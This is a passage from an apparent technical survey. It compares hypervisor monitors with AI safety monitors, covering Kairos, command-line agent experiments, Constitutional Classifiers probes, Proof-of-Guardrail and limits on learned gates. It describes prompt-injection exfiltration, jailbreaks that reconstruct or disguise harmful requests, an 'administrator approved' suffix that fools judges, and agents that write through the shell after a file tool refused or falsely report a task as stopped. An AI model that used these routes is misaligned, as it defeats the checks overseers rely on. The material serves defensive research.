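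Livewire and SIM made the guest wait for a decision, but Kairos can let the agent continue while a decision is pending. Hempel and colleagues wanted this because a single action often looks the same in honest work and in an attack. In their example, the agent reads an online guide with instructions to install a script that runs automatically whenever someone saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. Kairos keeps the new script out of the real folder while the agent continues. When the agent saves its work, the script runs inside the virtual machine and tries to send out a private key. Kairos refuses that request and then discards the script.

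How Kairos holds an action depends on whether anyone outside would notice it:

- It can stage a file write or deletion. The change goes to a separate layer that only the agent can read, and the real folder stays as it was until Kairos applies the layer.
- It can delay a request that changes something elsewhere, such as posting a message, if the agent doesn't need the real answer. Kairos keeps the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
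- It can only allow or block a request whose answer the agent needs, such as fetching a web page, and it has to decide before sending it.

Kairos can undo a staged change but cannot erase the agent's memory of it, so it has to notify the agent when it refuses an action. The prototype keeps only one group of held actions open at a time, so another action that needs holding forces a decision on the earlier group.

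The operator's policy settles most cases. Kairos blocks any action that a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that control it, such as an email's recipient, come from a trusted source and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It sends everything else to a person or a language model, which the paper calls an oracle. If the model fails or returns an unreadable answer, Kairos blocks the action.

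Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three sets of prompt-injection attacks, which place the attacker's instructions in text the agent reads. In the third set, AutoDojo, the attacker rewrites its instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Test set | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
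|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The figures without a defence for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from the developers of those test sets. The agents used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which are well behind current models. During attacks in AgentDyn, whose tasks are open-ended, the agent completed 37.1% of its proper tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it, because later steps often depended on something Kairos was holding.

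A strict version of Kairos refused everything the policy could not approve. On AgentDojo, it stopped about as many attacks as the full version but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, while the oracle and the holding made the system usable.

These tests did not exercise the virtual machine, because the tools in all three sets are simulated objects in a program's memory and no real file or network operation crosses a boundary. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event for Kairos to evaluate. The low attack rates are therefore evidence for the policy and the oracle, but the case that every action passes through the monitor rests on the design. The researchers did run the real boundary to measure its speed, and it added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per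 network request. They say that properly testing a monitor like theirs requires a benchmark with real system effects, which does not yet exist.

Kairos logs the agent's traffic to the company that runs the model but always lets it through, on the assumption that the company does not help the attacker. It also does not hold the agent's replies to the user, and Hempel and colleagues exclude harm done by that text alone. This leaves a gap, because a reply can contain an image link whose address contains stolen data. If the user's browser loads the image, the data leaves from the user's computer, and Kairos never handles the request.

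Even so, the case that every action passes through the monitor is stronger for Kairos than for ARM. ARM's operator has to make sure that no tool, script or library bypasses the proxy, whereas Kairos's operator has to check the connections of one virtual machine, and the hypervisor blocks all other routes.

### Thirteen experiments on command-line agents

Developers already run agents whose safety checks cover only some of the routes to an action. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined three command-line agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. It looked for agent counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Eleven had a counterpart that worked in essentially the same way, 14 existed in a different form, and 65 had no counterpart. The other 26 were "degraded", meaning that the function exists but its protection depends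 on the model's compliance or on a check that another route avoids.

Most of these verdicts come from documentation and analysis. Thirteen experiments tested 25 of the mechanisms in containers with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which showed whether the agent program would block an action without relying on the model to refuse. In others, a real model, the same one for all three programs, chose the tool calls. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and refined it for 7. The verdicts on the other 2 changed from missing to degraded.

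The clearest example of the problem is file access in Gemini CLI. Its file tool refuses to write outside the project folder, even in bypass mode, which turns off the usual approvals. But its shell tool, which runs commands, has no such check in that mode. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the forbidden file through the shell, and in four of them the file tool had already refused. Nobody had told the model to attack anything, and it used the shell to finish its task.

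Bypass mode is the worst case. In the more restrictive modes, Codex CLI's kernel sandbox and Claude Code's approval prompt stopped the write. The sandbox covers the whole Codex process, so the agent cannot avoid it by switching tools.

Network access had a similar gap. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI block requests to internal machines, but a shell command could reach one under all three programs. The real model reached one this way in all five runs under Codex CLI and in one of five under Gemini CLI, but never tried to under Claude Code.

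Several other boundaries held only because the model behaved well:

- If another program changes a file between the agent's reading and writing it, most of the write tools will overwrite the change. The real model kept the other program's change in all 99 valid runs, usually by reading the file again or adding to the end.
- Any of the three agents can read secrets that belong to another process of the same user. When asked to read one, the model printed it in all five runs under Codex CLI and four of five under Claude Code, but masked it every time under Gemini CLI.

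A different model, or the same model with different instructions, might behave differently in any of these cases. The cases give no assurance against an agent that has turned hostile.

The experiments also found gaps in what happens after a check. Sub-agents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task, had the same write access as their parents in all 45 runs, so a restriction on the parent must also cover them. Claude Code could report that it had stopped a task while the task's process kept running, so a monitor that ordered the stop and relied on the report would wrongly treat the action as ended. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode, and all three programs accepted a forged record as a message from the user when they resumed a session. A classifier that takes its input from such a transcript can therefore assess a false record of events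 even when the classifier itself runs correctly.

Li and colleagues conclude that placing a check outside the model is "necessary but not sufficient". Rules in a prompt meet none of Anderson's requirements. An external check can meet them only for the routes it covers. The researchers add that a monitor that is itself a model still has to read text from the agent it judges.

### The Hugging Face incident

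Hempel and colleagues cite the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as a case of agents compromising infrastructure far outside their task.

An agent can get that far either by breaking a barrier or by using a route that nobody had closed. A stronger hypervisor helps only when a barrier was broken.

### How to establish coverage for one deployment

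An operator can begin by listing every permitted connection out of the agent's runtime and identifying the mechanism that blocks all others. For a tool-call proxy, that mechanism might be a firewall that lets the agent's machine contact only the proxy. For Kairos, it is the virtual machine. Without such a mechanism, the operator knows only that nobody has found another route yet, so Anderson's objection to break-in tests applies.

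Tests can still find mistakes in the list. Li and colleagues used a script in place of the model, which suits this purpose because a well-behaved model may never attempt the forbidden action. The script should attempt each forbidden effect through every tool the agent has, including the shell and any sub-agents, in every permission mode that people will use. Runs with a real model add less evidence than they seem to, because five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 57%, based on Li and colleagues' 95% confidence interval.

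The tester also has to check the machine rather than the agent's messages, and count a block only if the agent attempted the action. In one of Li and colleagues' runs, a tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent program had refused. In another, an experiment on leftover data seemed to pass because the web page had never arrived and so could not leave any data behind.

The operator can also check a running system by comparing the monitor's decisions with an independent record of what the agent's machine did, such as a kernel log for files and a gateway log for traffic. If an action appears in the record without a matching decision, some route avoids the monitor. If an approved action is missing from the record, either nothing happened or the agent did something else instead. The agent must not be able to edit either record, since it could then make the two agree.

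Finally, the operator can switch the monitor off and try an action on each route. If the action goes ahead, either the monitor fails open or that route never depended on it. The results apply only to the version and configuration tested, and adding a tool, a plugin or a new kind of sub-agent can open an untested route.

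## The view that a monitor outside the model sees too little

A monitor can receive every action an agent takes and still lack the facts it needs to apply its policy. Hypervisor researchers had this problem, called the semantic gap, as soon as they moved monitors out of the guest, because the monitors could then read only raw memory. A safety classifier outside the model's runtime may have a similar problem.

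### Listing a guest's processes from outside

A program inside Linux can ask the kernel which processes are running. A monitor outside the guest cannot rely on the answer, since a rootkit may have altered the code that gives it. The monitor has to rebuild the list from raw memory, and Jain and colleagues describe the usual method:

1. Find the start of the kernel's process list, which has a known name, init_task.
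2. Look up the layout of a process descriptor, the record the kernel keeps for each process. The kernel's source code defines which bytes hold the owner's ID, for example, and which hold the address of the next descriptor.
3. Interpret the bytes at the start of the list according to that layout.
4. Go to the next descriptor and repeat until the list ends.

Jiang, Wang and Xu's *Stealthy Malware Detection and Monitoring through VMM-Based "Out-of-the-Box" Semantic View Reconstruction* describes VMwatcher, which used the guest's own definitions to rebuild a view of its processes, files and kernel modules. This view was close enough to the original that ordinary antivirus products, such as Symantec AntiVirus, could scan the guest from outside. VMwatcher also compared its process list with the guest's own, as Livewire's lie detector did.

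A monitor that finds processes by following the kernel's list will miss any that a rootkit has removed from it. Linux keeps that list for programs that display processes. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, uses a separate record, so a process that the rootkit removes from the list but leaves in the scheduler's record keeps running.

Srivastava, Singh and Giffin, in *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, used this attack on XenAccess, a library for inspecting guests under Xen. Their kernel module called one of Linux's own functions to remove a process from the process list, and a monitor in a separate virtual machine could no longer find it. They hid a kernel module in a similar way. XenAccess also watches the guest's disk for changes, so they created a small disk in the guest's memory and put a modified copy of a system program there. None of these attacks tampered with the monitor.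 Its execution integrity was intact and it examined the guest's real memory and disk, but it still reached the wrong verdict.

A more thorough monitor could search all of the guest's memory for anything that looks like a process descriptor. It could also check whether the page table in use belongs to a process on the list. Jain and colleagues point out that a search can raise a false alarm if it happens while the kernel is halfway through an update, and that a rootkit can run as a thread inside a legitimate process, which leaves no extra process to find.

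### The weak gap and the strong gap

In their 2014 survey, Jain and colleagues argued that researchers were using "semantic gap" for two problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that interpret raw memory as processes and files. The strong semantic gap is the problem of getting correct answers from those tools when an attacker is using the guest's kernel to deceive them.

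They considered the weak gap largely solved. It had been a big job. One study found 29,488 core data structures of 231 types in a running Linux kernel, and each new kernel version can change their layout. But researchers had automated much of the work with tools that analysed the kernel's source code or learned the layouts by observing a clean copy of the system.

The strong gap was unsolved. A hostile kernel could swap two fields in a data structure or add meaningless ones, and a tool that had learned the original layout would misread it. Jain and colleagues found that all existing solutions assumed the guest was benign, which often contradicted the reason for putting the monitor outside. The tools might cope with a rootkit that arrived later, but only if it left the kernel's code unchanged and broke some rule the tools were checking.

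One partial answer was to look for rules that an attacker cannot safely break. Researchers changed individual fields in a clean kernel's data structures and recorded which changes crashed the kernel. A monitor can rely on those fields more than on the others, because a rootkit that falsified them would crash the machine it was hiding in.

### Wizard

Srivastava and colleagues built a prototype, Wizard, that uses only events the hypervisor can observe directly, not the contents of the guest's memory. In the version of Xen they used, a program's system call passes through the hypervisor on its way to the guest's kernel. When the kernel needs the hardware, it must send its own request to Xen. Wizard checks whether the kernel's requests are normal for the system call that led to them.

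Wizard first needs training on normal activity. While someone typed at the keyboard, the system call "read" led to four different sequences of requests, none longer than two requests. The researchers then installed LVTES, a keylogger that changes the kernel's handling of "read" so that it also writes each keystroke to a hidden file. The extra writing produced four new sequences, each three to five requests long, which revealed the keylogger without using the kernel's own records. Wizard slowed copying a large file by 25% and compiling a kernel by 16%, but did not measurably slow converting a video.

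Wizard still depends on the guest being uncompromised during training, because it learns the behaviour of any rootkit already there as normal. Srivastava and colleagues also expected Wizard to do less well against attacks that only change data in memory, which probably include the one they used to hide a process from XenAccess. They tested one keylogger and did not measure false alarms.

### What later work has changed

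Work on the weak gap has continued, partly because software keeps changing. Fellicious, Reiser and Granitzer (2025), in *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis*, trained machine-learning models to recognise data structures in raw memory, so that experts would not have to update the rules by hand. All their methods had F1 scores above 0.8 when given enough information about how the memory was allocated. Such models could help an investigator decide where to look, but they are much less exact than reading a known layout.

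A monitor in the hypervisor cannot read the memory of a confidential virtual machine. 00SEVen, a system for AMD processors, instead puts the monitor in a protected layer inside the guest. *RealmEye* (Qu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) puts it in the trusted firmware that manages confidential virtual machines on Arm processors. RealmEye can schedule its own scans, so a malicious hypervisor cannot alert a rootkit to remove its traces before a scan.

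RealmEye reads memory without relying on the guest's operating system, but its results still depend on that system, although Qu and colleagues say they do not. It lists processes by following the kernel's own list. It found a process hidden by the rootkit Diamorphine, which filters what users are shown but leaves that list intact. A rootkit that removed the process from the list, as Srivastava and colleagues did, would probably escape this check. RealmEye also looks for altered entries in the system call table, which would catch some of these rootkits. It depends on fewer parties than earlier monitors did, but it does not close the strong semantic gap.

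### What a monitor can read of a model

A monitor of a language model has three kinds of evidence: the text the model outputs, any reasoning it writes before answering, and its internal activations. The model produces all three, much as a guest's kernel writes its own process list.

For some policies, the text output has no semantic gap. If a policy forbids giving users instructions for making a nerve agent, it restricts the reply itself, whereas a process list is only a record of what is running and can be false. A gap exists when the meaning of the text depends on something the monitor has not read, such as code words agreed earlier in the conversation, or when the policy is about the model's purpose. For example, the command to delete a folder of logs is the same whether the agent is freeing disk space or destroying evidence.

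A model's written reasoning, usually called a chain of thought, may reveal that purpose. Jain and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for kernels, in which the guest is modified to give the hypervisor evidence of what it is doing. The hypervisor could check that evidence against page tables and registers, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a model's written reasoning describes the computation behind its answer. In September 2026 OpenAI reported a decline in chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how much a monitor can learn from this reasoning.

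Activations are the closest equivalent of a guest's raw memory, but nobody designed them with fields that a monitor can look up. The Linux source code gives the position of every field in the process descriptor. Training a model produces no such record of where to find "is helping to make a weapon", so a developer has to learn the pattern from labelled examples, as some hypervisor tools learned kernel structures from a clean system. The makers of those tools could check their results against a true list of processes. For harmful intent, a developer has only labels assigned by people or other models, so even the weak gap remains unsolved for models.

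An attacker also has less precise control over a model's activations than over a kernel's memory. A rootkit can write a chosen value to a chosen address, whereas someone who writes a prompt influences all the activations that follow but cannot set them one by one. This makes deceiving the monitor harder. But kernels have some rules that an attacker cannot break. For example, a hidden process must still be in the scheduler's record to run. Researchers have not established that any pattern of activations is equally unavoidable when a model helps with something harmful.

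Wizard's approach carries over better because it is based on effects. An agent that steals a key has to send it somewhere, and a monitor such as Kairos can stop the transfer without inferring what the model intended. But Wizard needed only four normal sequences for "read", and an agent's ordinary work is far too varied for such a short list.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's research on its own classifiers shows what a monitor can detect from text alone and what activations add. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) protected a model with two classifiers that read only text. One read the prompt, and the other read the reply and updated its score with every new token, so it could stop a harmful reply partway through. Both were language models trained on examples that another model had generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and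 forbidden kinds of content.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak of a prototype guarded by classifiers. Such a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In over 3,000 hours, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The prototype refused too many harmless requests for general use. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

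One participant's apparent universal jailbreak came from a fault in the software around the classifier. The software released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past this design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful question through harmless text, for example as the outputs of several functions in a program, and asks the model to put it back together. In an obfuscation attack, the user asks for a disguised answer, such as one that calls dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". The output classifier receives the whole answer but not the prompt that explains the disguise.

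Disguises also make the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The range worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The first improvement gave the external monitor more text. The new monitor, called an exchange classifier, reads the prompt and then each part of the reply together with the prompt. Red-teamers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts against it, compared with 13 in 695,000 against a version of the older design. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight test questions. The exchange classifier took 50% more compute to run, but closing this part of the gap did not require access to the model's internals.

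Cunningham and colleagues then used a cascade to reduce the computation required. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a larger classifier. The small classifier can be overcautious because flagging an exchange only triggers this second check, not a refusal.

### How the activation probe works

Next, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. For each token t, the probe computes

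p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers at that token, W is a list of learned weights, one for each activation, and b is a learned constant. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1 that the exchange is harmful.

Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless question, and only one goes on to something harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's scores towards 50% throughout the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so it could score the beginning as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not get an exchange flagged. In use, a running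 average serves the same purpose and requires storing only one number.

The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little work. In the researchers' example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with attacks by people whose work was not in its training data. The probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging its scores with the Haiku classifier's worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe also agreed with the Haiku classifier less often than another text classifier did. This is the paper's best evidence that activations contain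 useful information that text classifiers miss. But the attacks were recorded in advance, so nobody had designed them to fool a probe.

### Cost, refusals and red-teaming

The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to the Haiku classifier. For those, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month starting 1 December 2025 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system makes decisions without acting on them.

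| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team attempts | Refusal rate on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with Haiku classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The system with the probe uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the cascade. Its refusal rate is a smaller improvement than Cunningham and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare its 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both text-only replacements refused less than the system with the probe.

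The red-team result is good but does not show how much the probe contributed. In about 1,736 hours, participants found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found an attack that got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But with only one discovery, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to 2.8 per 100,000 attempts, above the 1.9 measured for the older design. The campaigns also used different guarded models and some different questions and rewards.

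A clean result in a bounty programme also doesn't prove that a system is secure. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### What access a probe needs

A probe needs the activations from every layer at every token, and using fewer layers made it less accurate. Activations exist only inside the model's runtime, so a customer or regulator who reaches the model over a network cannot use a probe unless the provider supplies the activations or the scores.

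A probe inside the model's runtime can still be out of an attacker's reach, because an agent's commands often run on the customer's computer while the model runs on the provider's servers. The risk is greater when the model and the agent's tools share a machine, or when an agent has access to the servers that run the model.

SIM's designers moved their monitor back into the guest to avoid switching delays, which saved about 5 microseconds per call. That saving is too small to justify keeping a text classifier in the model's runtime. In a 2026 test on very different hardware, one call to Llama Guard 3 took about 421 milliseconds, roughly 90,000 times as long.

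Moving activations to a monitor outside the model could cause significant delay. The model in Cunningham and colleagues' example has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 188,416 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a reply of 1,000 tokens would produce about 377 megabytes of activations, compared with a few kilobytes of text. A prompt of 20,000 tokens would produce about 7.5 gigabytes. When the researchers trained their probes, moving activations out of the GPU's fast memory took so long that it was better to recompute them. They did not report how much the transfer would slow a model in use.

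Three designs could avoid moving so much data. The runtime could calculate the probe's score and send out only that, one number per token, but an attacker inside the runtime could then change the number. A separate machine with its own copy of the model could recompute the activations from the text, but that would require a second set of expensive hardware. Guillotine's hypervisor cores could read the activations directly from the model's memory, but Guillotine has not been built.

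Anthropic's final design also depends on the probe to select exchanges for the Haiku classifier, which receives only those with a high enough probe score. The classifier reads only text and could run on a separate, well-protected machine, but an intruder in the runtime could still prevent it from being called by keeping that score low. The operator could remove this dependence by sending every exchange to the classifier, which would require about 18 times as many classifier calls.

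## The view that isolation protects the classifier but not its verdict

Isolation does not prevent a classifier from labeling a dangerous tool call harmless, even when the classifier runs on a machine that no attacker can alter and receives every call in full.

### How S4 can hold while the verdict is wrong

SIM's requirement S4 was that an attacker cannot change what the monitor does once it is running. A classifier can meet the same requirement, because its weights go through the same arithmetic whatever text arrives. The argument that this is not enough has four steps:

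1. S4 protects the monitor's code, the data that controls its execution, and the other software it needs in order to run.
2. A classifier's verdict depends on all of these and also on the text. The classifier gives a text x a score s(x) and flags the text if the score reaches a threshold θ.
3. Isolation keeps s and θ as the developer set them, but an attacker may write some or all of x.
4. The attacker can therefore search for a harmful text whose score is below θ. Given that text, the classifier runs exactly as intended and gives the wrong answer.

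*Secure System Virtualization* (2020) describes a monitor placed outside the guest as tamper-proof, which is a claim about the first step only.

The argument applies to any monitor that reads data an attacker can write, including some hypervisor-based monitors. But checks differ greatly in how hard it is to find an input that produces the wrong answer.

| Check | Who writes the input | What an attacker needs for a wrong verdict |
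|---|---|---|
| Is this page both writable and executable? (SecVisor) | The hypervisor | A flaw in the hypervisor |
| Is this module's hash on the approved list? (SecVisor, NICKLE) | Possibly the attacker | Different code with the same hash |
| Is this program's name on the approved list? (SIM's test monitor) | Possibly the attacker | Probably just malware with an approved name |
| Is this text harmful? (a safety classifier) | Possibly the attacker | A harmful text that scores below the threshold |

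The page permission is the safest of these. The hypervisor sets it, the guest cannot change it, and the rule is about the permission itself, not something it is supposed to indicate. The hash check is nearly as safe, even if an attacker wrote the module, because finding different code with the same hash is infeasible with a sound hash function. SIM's list of names is much weaker, even though it involves no learning.

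A classifier's developer has no safeguard comparable to the difficulty of matching a hash. There are countless ways to word a harmful request, and the developer can test only some of them.

### Proof-of-Guardrail, step by step

Someone who uses a developer's agent, such as a Telegram bot, usually has only the developer's word that a safety classifier checks its replies. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the developer to prove this without publishing the agent. The agent runs inside a trusted execution environment, along with an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program that handles all the agent's inputs and outputs.

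1. Measurement. When the wrapper and the guardrail load, the hardware records a hash of their code. The developer then adds the private agent, which the hash does not cover.
2. Commitment. A user sends a message x. The wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail, gets a response r, and computes a hash of x and r together.
3. Signature. The trusted execution environment signs a document that contains both hashes. The signing key belongs to the platform, and the developer has no access to it.
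4. Verification. The user checks the signature with the platform's public key. The user also computes the expected hash of the published code, and the hash of x and r, and compares them with the hashes in the document.

If the signature is valid, the document came from a genuine trusted execution environment. If the code hash matches, the guardrail was the published one. If the last hash matches, the response is the one the guardrail checked for this message, so a developer who skipped the guardrail for one reply could not reuse the document from another.

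Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed document 100 times, and the response 100 times. Verification detected every change, which shows that they implemented the checks correctly. They did not try to break into the enclave or steal its signing key, which physical attacks have done with other trusted execution environments.

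The protection made the guardrails and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower. A call to Llama Guard 3 took 547 milliseconds on average instead of 421. Signing added about 98 milliseconds, and the user's check took 5. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a typical server that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the enclave has to keep the whole guardrail system in memory.

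In these tests, Llama Guard 3 ran outside the enclave. The wrapper called it through an outside company's service, so the code hash covered the instructions for making the call but not the classifier's weights. Jin and colleagues let users decide whether to trust such a service. KNOX avoids this gap by including a hash of each model's weights in its attested record.

Jin and colleagues also measured the guardrail's accuracy. On examples from ToxicChat, a set of conversations with chatbots, Llama Guard 3 flagged 54% of the unsafe examples (a recall of 0.54), and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe (a precision of 0.59). A user could therefore hold a valid proof for a response that the guardrail had wrongly passed.

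They warn that a proof "should not yet be interpreted or advertised as proof of safety". The guardrail has to be open source so that the user can compute the expected hash, but this also lets a dishonest developer test ways to get past it. In their example, the developer of a financial news agent finds wording that gets false advice past the guardrail, then presents a genuine proof with every reply.

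The design also has a weakness in execution integrity. The hash does not cover the agent, so an agent that can run commands inside the enclave might disable the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code.

### How much isolation is worth

A simple formula gives an idea of how much a developer gains by isolating a classifier. Let t be the probability that an attacker tampers with the classifier successfully, b the probability that a harmful output bypasses it, and r its recall. The classifier stops a harmful output only if nobody has tampered with it, the output reaches it, and it recognises the harm. If these are independent, the share of harmful outputs that pass is

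1 − (1 − t)(1 − b)r

The table uses the recall of 0.54 from Jin and colleagues' test and a much better recall of 0.99. The values of t and b are illustrative, not measurements.

| Tampering (t) | Bypass (b) | Harm that passes, r = 0.54 | Harm that passes, r = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 73.3% | 51.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 47.1% | 3.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 46.0% | 1.0% |

If an attacker can tamper with the classifier half the time, isolation helps a lot at either level of recall. Once tampering and bypass are down to 1% each, eliminating them barely helps the weaker classifier, which still misses 46% of the harm. With the stronger classifier, eliminating them cuts the harm that gets through by two thirds. Isolation and accuracy therefore do not substitute for each other, and isolation helps more when the classifier is accurate.

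The formula assumes independence, which is reasonable for accidents because an agent that deletes the wrong folder by mistake has not chosen its command to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. But an adaptive attacker tries whatever is easiest. If isolation makes tampering hard, the attacker spends the time on rewording instead, so the measure that lowered t also lowers r. The relevant figure is then recall on texts written to defeat this particular classifier, which is likely to be lower than recall on a standard test set.

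An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a recall of 0.54, five attempts are enough for a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from the ones that fail. The operator can make this harder by limiting attempts or closing accounts that keep triggering the classifier.

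### What a runtime check can enforce

The formula treats recall as given. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, asks which policies a check on an agent's actions can guarantee at all, and what the check costs in blocked legitimate work. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies:

- P1: it must never email personal information to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
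- P2: it must never pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day.
- P3: after the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

A program can check P2 and P3 exactly with a running total and a record of whether the user has revoked access. P1 depends on whether a text contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide.

Ray proves that a gate can block every violation of policies such as P2 and P3 without interfering with permitted behaviour, provided it can recognise a violation before the action takes effect and has enough memory to do so. The gate cannot enforce a rule that every payment must eventually have a confirmation. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate cannot determine whether a confirmation will follow, and it cannot reverse the payment later. The theorem assumes that every check in the gate's rules returns a correct result, so it gives no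 guarantee for P1 with a learned judge.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, to learned judges. A learned judge can miss violations or block harmless actions, and changing its threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The information the judge receives limits how good this trade-off can be, and no threshold or combination of judges using the same information can beat that limit. Moving a classifier to another machine gives it no more information about the text, so isolation cannot improve the limit.

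This second result assumes that blocking an action does not affect what the agent tries next, but in practice it often does. Ray ran a small agent 949 times under attack on AgentDojo, the test set also used for Kairos, once without a gate and once with each of two learned gates.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
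| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The lighter gate had no statistically significant effect on attacks. The stricter gate clearly worked, but it blocked most of what the agent tried to do. In one group of tasks, no attack succeeded with or without a gate, yet the stricter gate reduced the share of tasks completed from 26.4% to 16.3%.

The gates also caused some attacks to succeed, because blocking a call led the agent to take different actions. In a second comparison of 389 matched runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. A developer cannot detect this effect by scoring a classifier on a fixed list of examples, and has to test the whole system with the classifier switched on.

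### A certificate and the attack that voids it

Ray shows how a developer can guarantee that a learned gate will let a violation through in no more than a target share δ of tasks, such as 5%. The developer collects n known violations and has the judge score them. For tasks of H steps, the developer then multiplies (n + 1) by δ/H, rounds down to a whole number k, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. If k is 0, the gate has to block everything.

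This needs many examples of violations. With 18 violations, single-step tasks and a 5% target, 19 × 0.05 is 0.95, which rounds down to 0, so the gate can't allow anything. For 20-step tasks, a developer who calibrates each step separately would need at least 399 violations before the gate could allow any action. Ray tested 23 judges with 35 violations, using half at a time to set the threshold. At the 5% target, the gate had to block every action for all 23. At 10%, a gate based on the model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of the harmless requests.

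The guarantee also assumes that future violations resemble the ones in the collection. An attacker has every reason to make sure that they don't. If rewording can raise the chance of a miss by up to η at each step, Ray's bound on the share of unsafe tasks rises from δ to

δ + Hη

For a 20-step task with a 5% target, an attacker who can add five percentage points per step raises the bound above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything. A developer could set a stricter threshold to allow for the attacker, but only with a proven upper limit on η. Ray lists how to prove such a limit for reworded text as an open problem.

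Ray measured one such rewording by adding a 16-token suffix to the text that each judge read. The suffix claimed that an administrator had already approved the action. Eight of the 11 judges then missed more violations, by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. The effect on the other three judges was not statistically clear, and two of them, both Claude models, missed fewer violations.

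This is direct evidence that attackers can change a verdict without touching the classifier. Nobody altered a judge's code, weights or threshold, yet one fixed sentence misled most of the judges. The test was limited to a single suffix, a single threshold and 35 violations, and the judges read short instructions without the rest of the agent's session. An attacker who tailored the wording to each judge would probably succeed more often, though judges with more context might be harder to mislead.

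### Llama Guard 3 on two kinds of violation

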